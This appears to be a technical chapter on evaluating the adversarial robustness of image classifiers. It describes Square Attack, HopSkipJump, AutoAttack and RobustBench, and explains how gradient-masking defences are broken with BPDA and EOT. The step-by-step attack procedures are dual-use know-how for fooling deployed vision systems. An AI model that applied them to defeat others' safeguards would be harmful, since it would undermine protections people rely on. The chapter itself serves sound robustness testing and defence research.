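Square Attack avoids the gradient altogether. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the ℓ∞ version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full limit ε, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set every value in the square to either ε above or ε below the original, again at random, and keep the values between 0 and 1.
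3. Query the network. If the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, keep the new square. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares, until the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 50 pixels wide in a 224×224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and the last squares are three pixels wide. The squares shrink for the same reason as the steps in APGD, so that the attack makes large changes first and then refines them.

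Under an ℓ2 limit, changing one region leaves less of the allowance for the others. The ℓ2 version therefore removes the change from one square window and uses the freed allowance in another.

Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the filters are also square. A changed region has the most influence on a filter's output when it covers all the pixels the filter is applied to. If the attack changes 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square completely covers a 3 × 3 filter at 16 positions, while a 3 × 12 rectangle covers it at only 10. On a ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

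They also compared it with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 0.05 (12.75/255) and up to 10,000 queries. Bandits estimates the gradient, and SignHunter estimates only its signs. The table gives each attack's average number of queries, with its failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
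| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone caused a misclassification for at least half the images. The networks were undefended, and the perturbation limit was about three times the usual 4/255.

Average query counts, like average distances, cover only the images on which an attack succeeds. In the ℓ2 test on Inception-v3, the SimBA attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and a third attack, Bandits, all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

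### Attacks that see only the label

Decision-based attacks use only the network's predicted label, which doesn't show whether an image is getting closer to being misclassified until the label changes. They therefore start from an image that the network already misclassifies, usually one very different from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Like minimum-norm attacks, they try to make the distance from the original small.

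The first widely applicable attack of this kind was the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack repeatedly tries a small random move along the decision boundary and towards the original image, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the size of its moves along the way. On standard image tasks, its final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient attacks.

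Each query in the Boundary Attack decides the fate of a single move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combine the labels from many queries to estimate a direction:

1. Add random noise to the original until the network misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, start from an image that the network assigns to the target class.
2. Find the boundary by bisection. Query the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat.
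3. At the boundary, try many small random changes. Give each a weight of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and average the weighted changes. The result points roughly into the misclassified region.
4. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if the label becomes correct.
5. Return to step 2 from the new point. The line back to the original now usually crosses the boundary closer to the original.

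Bisection is cheap. If the starting point is at a distance of 8, ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.008.

Step 3 has to happen at the boundary, because farther away all the small changes would give the same label. For an image with two pixel values, suppose raising the first or lowering the second gives a wrong label, and the opposite changes give the correct one. The weighted average of the four changes is (0.5, −0.5), so the attack raises the first value and lowers the second.

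Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than earlier decision-based attacks. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences on MNIST, given the same number of queries.

### Results from recent benchmarks

BlackboxBench covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks, in 14,950 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the later version of the benchmark, the best query-based attacks were hybrids that use a source network to guide their queries. MCG was the best attack when the classifier returns scores, and CISA was the best when it returns only labels. Square Attack was the best score-based attack that relies on random search.

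The best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which splits the image into blocks and transforms each block differently. Zheng and colleagues also tried 98 pairs of transfer attacks. The most successful pair combined SIA with averaging the logits of several source models, and fooled the target models 78.5% of the time on average.

Some images resisted every query-based attack, or were misclassified only after many queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted the class boundaries around a sample of these images and found that the images lay far from any boundary. Most attacks also needed more queries per success against ConvNeXt than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19.

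Adversarial training greatly reduces these success rates at small perturbation limits. The table shows the results of Djilani and colleagues at a limit of 4/255. Attacks that need a source network used a standard one. LGV is a transfer attack that trains its source network further to collect many versions of it, and TREMBA is a hybrid attack. The last row gives AutoAttack, which mostly uses gradients, for comparison.

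| Attack | Information used | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | source network | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| TREMBA | source networks and scores | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| BASES | source networks and scores | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Square Attack | scores | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| SignFlip | labels | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.4% |
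| AutoAttack | gradients and scores | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack on both robust networks, but it succeeded only about a third as often as AutoAttack. The hybrid attacks rank highest on BlackboxBench but did worse than Square Attack on these networks. Their use of standard source networks is probably one reason, since BASES did much better against robust targets when its source networks were also robust.

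The same attack can have very different success rates in different benchmarks. In BlackboxBench's tests on defended ImageNet networks, SignFlip succeeded more than 70% of the time, even though it had to make the network predict a specific wrong class. Different perturbation limits and query budgets probably explain much of the gap. When Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 16/255, SignFlip, Square Attack and TREMBA each succeeded more than 20% of the time against ordinary adversarial training, while the other attacks did not.

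Reported success rates also depend on which images are counted. Djilani and colleagues count an image only if the attack changes its predicted class, while Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those that the network got wrong before the attack. On Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, gradient-based transfer attacks all had success rates between 39.7% and 49.7%. Since even the weakest attacks scored almost 40%, most of the counted images were probably ones that the network already misclassified before the attack.

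### Simulating an attacker with limited access

Testers can use these attacks to estimate what an attacker without the network's weights could do. The estimate holds only for the access and effort tested, so testers should report whether the attacker saw scores or labels, how many queries they allowed per image, and which source networks they used. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because a real attacker may have to submit a file, and rounding the pixel values to save it can weaken the change.

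White-box rankings are a good first guide to robustness against black-box attacks, but they can mislead. Djilani and colleagues found that networks with better AutoAttack results generally resisted black-box attacks better too, although the trend disappeared among the best four. One of those four, which ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet list when they chose it, combines a robust network with a standard one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, probably because its standard half shares many weaknesses with the standard networks used to create the attacks.

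### Checking whether a gradient attack has failed

Black-box attacks are also used to check white-box results. A white-box attacker has more information, so if a black-box attack finds many more errors within the same limit, the white-box attack has probably failed for technical reasons. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly for this purpose.

Andriushchenko and colleagues took the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0.

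| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% |
| Bandits | 80.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% |

PGD alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 43 points, even with 100 starts. Two of the black-box attacks, Bandits and SignHunter, would also have missed the problem. Bandits measures slopes over short distances, so it can fail wherever the true gradient is useless. SignHunter only tries changing every pixel value by the same magnitude, which is a poor choice under an ℓ2 limit. Square Attack compares images that differ by large amounts, so it can find an error on the far side of a flat region.

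A small difference is weaker evidence. On another robust MNIST network, Square Attack lowered the best known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%, but it used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, so it may simply have searched more thoroughly.

If a black-box attack finds no adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, that is also only weak evidence that the gradient attack worked. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients from RobustBench because the attacks that still work on them are weaker than gradient attacks. They also note that a public ranking based on RayS, a decision-based attack, tends to overestimate robustness, even compared with the defences' original evaluations.

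Some defences target attacks that query the network. One, called AAA, alters the network's scores so that score-based attacks move in the wrong direction, and it sharply reduced their success in BlackboxBench. AAA was not designed to stop decision-based attacks, which use only labels, and transfer attacks do not use the target's scores. If a network's scores may have been altered, a tester should also run a decision-based attack and a transfer attack from a similarly trained network.

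## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Until 2020, most papers that proposed a defence tested it with attacks that its designers had chosen and tuned. Croce and Hein argued that this made a new defence very hard to judge without an independent test. Even papers that tried to follow the published advice on testing sometimes made mistakes. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, which a tester can run on any network after choosing only the norm and the perturbation limit. It became the standard test on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust networks. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

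### Why four attacks

| Order | Attack | Fixed settings | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | uses the most common loss |
| 2 | APGD with the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | still has a gradient when the logits are very large |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | looks for the smallest change instead of the highest loss |
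| 4 | Square Attack | one run of up to 5,000 queries (forward passes) | needs no gradient |

Targeting the nine highest-scoring wrong classes usually makes APGD stronger, and it makes FAB practical on datasets with many classes. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step, or 1,000 gradients on ImageNet, while targeted FAB compares only two classes at a time. Targeted FAB also gave a lower robust accuracy in 29 of 32 tests on CIFAR-10.

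Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail in different circumstances. The table shows the robust accuracy of six networks against each attack alone, run on all the test images, and against all four combined. In the combined result, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The first five networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network or defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
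|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% | 57.23% |
| Controlling neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
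| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these networks. FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. On the sensible-learning network, the attacks together lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than the best single attack, because they broke different images.

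Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. On the 49 networks in the main comparison, it was never more than 12 points behind the strongest attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

### How a run proceeds

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in the order listed above, each on the images that survived the earlier ones.

In a small example on the RobustBench project page, Croce and colleagues tested the network trained with unlabelled images on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a faster version of AutoAttack with only two attacks. Before the attacks, the network classified 46 images (92%) correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, leaving 27 (54%). Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss was run on only those 27 and broke one more, which reduced accuracy to 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from another software library had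 left 58%.

The same network has 59.53% accuracy under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. The 52% measured with the weaker attack is lower, but it comes from only 50 images, so its standard error is seven percentage points.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. Of these networks, 49 always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of those 49. For the remaining network, it measured 0.03 percentage points more than the published figure, which came from a test that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

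The median drop was about four points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain a few of the smallest differences, but not the large drops.

The new figures also changed the defences' ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two highest published robust accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' older method fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which put it above both.

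Defences with random components needed a modified version of AutoAttack. It averages 20 gradients for each APGD step, because a single gradient reflects only one random draw. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. The modified version leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. In all nine tests of randomised defences, this version found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

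Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### Entry rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack, and accept only networks on which they expect a fixed test to be reliable. There are three restrictions:

- *No zero gradients.* The network's output must in general have a non-zero gradient with respect to the image. A network that first rounds the pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value.
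- *No randomness.* The same image must always produce the same output. Otherwise the predicted class can change from one run to the next, and robust accuracy needs a different definition.
- *No optimisation loop.* The network must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, for example to clean the image up first. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

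Croce and colleagues argue that these defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They exempt defences with provable guarantees from that criticism and promise to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the maintainers use to repeat the evaluation. They can list a network temporarily without a copy, but they mark the result as unverified.

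With the designers' permission, the maintainers add the networks to a public collection called the Model Zoo. A tester can load any of them with two lines of code, without reconstructing its design and input scaling. The collection also helps attack developers, who used to test new attacks mainly on two well-known defences. By 2020 the best and second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, so an attack could rank first by suiting that one network.

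### The reliability flag and the best known result

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that satisfies the rules. The maintainers noticed this with k-Winners-Take-All, a design in which each layer keeps its largest values and sets the others to zero. After the three gradient attacks had finished, Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy by more than 10 points, a sign that the gradient attacks had failed. When the maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

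They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) below what the gradient attacks left. The leaderboard flags such entries as potentially unreliable.

The leaderboard lists each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found within the same limit. It ranks the networks by the second figure. These are some of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, as RobustBench showed it in April 2026.

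| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | – |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD adapted to the defence |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% | AutoAttack adapted to the defence |
| 16 | Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | transferred examples |
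| 37 | PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 87.35% | 58.63% | 58.50% | an additional targeted attack |
| 94 | k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | more runs of Square Attack |
| 99 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The network in last place has higher clean accuracy than the one in first place, but AutoAttack made it misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly. Four published defences also had robust accuracy below 1.5%.

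The neural ODE entry takes an existing robust network and adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 66.58% for the original network and 71.28% for the extended one, an apparent gain of almost five points. But when testers used APGD to make adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the extended one, the extended network's robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original's 66.58%. The entry ranked sixteenth, but would have ranked fourth on its AutoAttack result alone.

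Sixteen of the 99 entries have a best known result below AutoAttack's. For 11 of them, the network's designers had added another targeted attack to AutoAttack, and the difference was at most 0.13 points. The other five differences were larger, from 0.4 to 11.1 points, and all involved networks with an unusual component: MeanSparse (twice), MixedNUTS, the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All.

This suggests that AutoAttack is accurate for plain adversarially trained networks and less dependable when a designer adds something to them. The evidence is incomplete, though, because an entry without a correction may be one that nobody has tried hard to break.

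Only two of those five were flagged, the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All. The MeanSparse entries lost 2.2 and 3.1 points without being flagged. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, another unflagged MeanSparse network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, which moved it from first place to second. The flag is marked "unknown" for about a third of the CIFAR-10 entries. A flag is therefore a good reason to test further, but its absence is weak evidence that the result is right.

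### Later lists and ImageNet

The project page from May 2026 lists 76 of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the same 15 at the top. No paper behind either list is more recent than 2024. The page also has the ImageNet ranking for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. Croce and colleagues' figures for six networks in that ranking are below.

| Rank | Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
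| 1 | Swin-L | transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | convolutional and transformer | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | convolutional | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| 25 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | convolutional | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | convolutional | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Transformers hold the top three places on ImageNet, but the best convolutional network is only 1.2 percentage points behind the leader, or 60 of the 5,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks hold the first 43 places. The networks differ in size and training, so neither leaderboard fairly compares the two types of design.

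### What a fixed test buys, and what it costs

The main benefit of a fixed test is that its results can be compared. Entries on the same list have faced the same attacks, with the same settings and perturbation limit, and the people who ran the test had no stake in the result. The published figures that Croce and Hein re-tested had none of these advantages, so defences that scored 36% and 27% when re-tested had looked better than one that scored 44%.

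Researchers can tune a defence to AutoAttack, even without meaning to. Someone who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack result is selecting partly for robustness and partly for anything else that makes these four attacks fail. AutoAttack is also convenient to use during development. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which introduced the defence of that name, describes quick checks with AutoAttack's first two attacks on 128 images, followed by fuller tests with all four attacks and with the version for randomised networks.

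An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85% of CIFAR-100 images, while AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52%. The gap shows how far a fixed test can fall short on an unusual design, though it does not prove that the defence was tuned to AutoAttack. RobustBench's rules would exclude this defence because it uses randomness.

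Some researchers also claim too much from a good AutoAttack result. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises a paper on Sabre, a defence whose designers claimed it was robust to adaptive attacks because AutoAttack had succeeded no more often than PGD. But AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so it is not adapted to any of them.

The leaderboard's entry rules exclude most randomised defences and those that clean up images with an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the ranking. Exclusion means that the standard test would not measure a defence reliably, not that the defence is weak.

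AutoAttack also cannot separate most ordinary networks, because they all score close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several qualities, used FGSM and PGD for its main robustness measure instead. It also cites an earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that the results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters when a detector runs alongside the classifier, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy, which counts every error caused by a change within the limit.

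### A cost that depends on the network

AutoAttack takes more computation on more robust networks because more of their images survive the early attacks and go on to the later ones. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes together on 13 networks under ℓ∞ limits. AutoAttack used 192 passes per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. Across their results, each extra percentage point of robust accuracy added roughly 96 passes per image.

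AutoAttack has no official setting that lets a tester choose the amount of computation in advance, whether to get a rough answer with less or to search harder with more. Croce and Hein did offer a larger version, AutoAttack+, which adds untargeted attacks, but it may find few additional adversarial examples. For the main network in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), AutoAttack+ took more than five times as much computation as the standard version and raised the attack success rate by 0.08%.

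### The maintainers' case for a standard test

RobustBench does not require an adaptive attack on every entry. Its maintainers say that such attacks have been very useful, but that they take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. They instead restrict which networks may enter, because they believe testers can usually estimate the robustness of the permitted networks accurately without an adaptive attack.

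They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on flagged entries, and describe the two kinds of test as complementary. The "best known" column draws on both, but it depends on volunteers to submit the adaptive attacks. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues say that too few people submitted them. A fixed test at least ensures that every entry is evaluated against a reasonably strong attack.

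### Shorter and stronger versions

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes by switching the attacks and some of their options on and off, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. These are the ℓ∞ results for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, with forward and backward passes counted together.

| Attacks run so far | Robust accuracy | Passes per image |
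|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 1,440 |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 |

The last two attacks used 78% of the passes and broke no additional images. On the other two adversarially trained networks, they changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Random starting points and averaging gradients over several passes also made almost no difference.

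On the fourth network, which used k-Winners-Take-All, the two APGD attacks left a robust accuracy of 23.3%, and adding Square Attack lowered it to 13.7%. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and keeping the full set for networks suspected of obscuring their gradients.

The problem with this advice is that testers often become suspicious because of Square Attack's results, and leaving it out also removes AutoAttack's warning. A sensible compromise would be to run it on a few hundred of the surviving images, which is enough to reveal a large failure. The advice may not extend to other datasets either. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on nearly every network that Croce and Hein tested. On one network, it left 88.0% robust accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the best gradient attack.

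Other proposals replace parts of the set. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes how the attack picks its target classes. AutoAttack takes the classes with the highest logits, but those are not always the easiest to reach, as the example in the description of DeepFool showed. MALT instead ranks the classes with a linear approximation of the network. Its main advantage is speed, since it runs more than five times faster than AutoAttack. It is also slightly stronger on some networks, and the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 includes two corrections from it, of 0.01 and 0.06 points.

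*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) recommends pairing targeted APGD with a new attack, PMA, which compares the classes' probabilities instead of their logits. It also reports that, on leading CIFAR-10 defences, a set of 17 attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did. That is a small error for a single network, but it is larger than the gap between many neighbours on the leaderboard.

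Croce and colleagues have said they will replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beats it on a wide range of networks with a similar amount of computation. The combinations that Scionis and colleagues built come close to meeting that condition under ℓ2, but not under ℓ∞, where most of the leaderboard's entries are.

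## How a defence can pass the test without being robust

Some defended networks withstand PGD even though many adversarial examples lie within the perturbation limit. PGD fails because the networks' gradients are useless for finding those examples, a problem called gradient masking. An attacker who finds them another way gets past the defence.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016. The method trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax. The second network learns to produce larger logits to compensate. Testing omits the division, so the logits entering the softmax are far larger than an ordinary network's.

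The cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero, as in the earlier example with logits of 400, 200 and 100, and PGD stops changing the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack still worked because it compares the logits directly. They also broke the defence by dividing the logits by a large constant, which makes the gradients usable again without changing any prediction.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on 100 images. A distilled network had 95% robust accuracy under the original type of attack and 99% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 1% under PGD on the logits and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss.

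Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in undefended convolutional networks trained on ballot images. The networks were often so confident that the probability of one of the two classes rounded to exactly 1. The usual DLR loss needs a third class, but a version modified for two classes made the attack work again.

### Three causes of useless gradients

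Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can spoil its gradients:

- *Non-differentiable steps.* Rounding the pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors can have the same result.
- *Randomness.* If a defence transforms the image at random, the gradient changes from one pass to the next.
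- *Very long computations.* Some defences run a network many times in a loop to clean up the image. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds together. If each of 100 rounds contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each contributes 1.5, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the seven.

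| Defence | Cause | Dataset | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | non-differentiable step | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | non-differentiable steps, randomness | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | long computation | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The attack worked on 45% of the images.

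The other two defences, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's robust accuracy below its published figure.

### Replacing a derivative: BPDA

A backward pass multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so a single step with a derivative of zero makes the whole gradient zero. To avoid this, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces its derivative on the backward pass with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

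The simplest case is a defence that cleans up the image with a step g before passing it to a classifier with loss L. The cleaned image resembles the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker treats the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25. A value of 0.60 becomes 0.50, where the loss has a slope of 3 with respect to the rounded value. The true gradient with respect to the original pixel is zero, because moving from 0.60 to 0.601 still gives 0.50. BPDA uses 3 instead, so the attack raises the pixel. After three steps of 0.01 it reaches 0.63, which rounds to 0.75, and the classifier receives a different input.

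Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope.

BPDA uses the smooth function only on the backward pass. Using it in both directions did not work against PixelDefend and was much less effective against thermometer encoding, because the attack was then searching for errors in a different classifier. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

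### Averaging over randomness: EOT

For a randomised defence, the attacker wants the gradient of the average loss over all the random transformations t. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates it from n random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 0.1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one draw has the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is correct 84% of the time. Each step then requires 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

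The designers of the resizing-and-padding defence tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of the possible transformations. They considered it computationally impossible to test against an attack that used more. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had adapted too closely to its fixed set. Using expectation over transformation (EOT), they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

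Some defences require an attack that combines BPDA and EOT. One input transformation randomly drops pixels and fills them in with a non-differentiable procedure, so the attack used BPDA for the filling-in and EOT for the random dropping.

When a defence uses a long clean-up loop g, an attacker can either use BPDA to skip the loop's derivative or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. For the second method, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z. On MNIST, this search showed that Defense-GAN's generator could produce adversarial examples, which a perfect clean-up step would not alter. Defense-GAN's actual clean-up is imperfect and altered them, so Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA for their final attack.

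### A recent case: MeanSparse

BPDA still changes results near the top of the RobustBench ranking. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes a finished, adversarially trained network and adds an operator before each activation function. The operator blocks small variations around the average value of each channel (the output of one filter). If a channel's average is 0.40 and the operator blocks variations of up to 0.05, then 0.37 and 0.44 both become 0.40. This removes some of an attack's effect, but it also makes the derivative zero throughout that range.

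RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks with the operator, along with the networks they modify.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack alone, the operator appeared to improve both networks, by 1.6 and 1.0 points. With BPDA, both modified networks scored lower than the originals. The difference for the first network is only 61 images out of 10,000, which is weak evidence that the operator does harm.

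### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- *A one-step attack beats an iterative one.* An iterative attack can correct its course after every step, so it should do better than FGSM. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- *A black-box attack beats a white-box one.* AutoAttack's reliability warning looks for this sign. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.
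- *An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reduce accuracy to 0%.* Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so the search must be failing.
- *Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.* If 100,000 random changes within the limit contain an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
- *A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.* Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. On one of the ballot networks, APGD's results did not get steadily stronger as the limit rose.

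Designers can misread these signs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) discusses a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% at that limit, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The designers had plotted accuracy against the limit and taken the falling curve as evidence that they had not masked the gradients.

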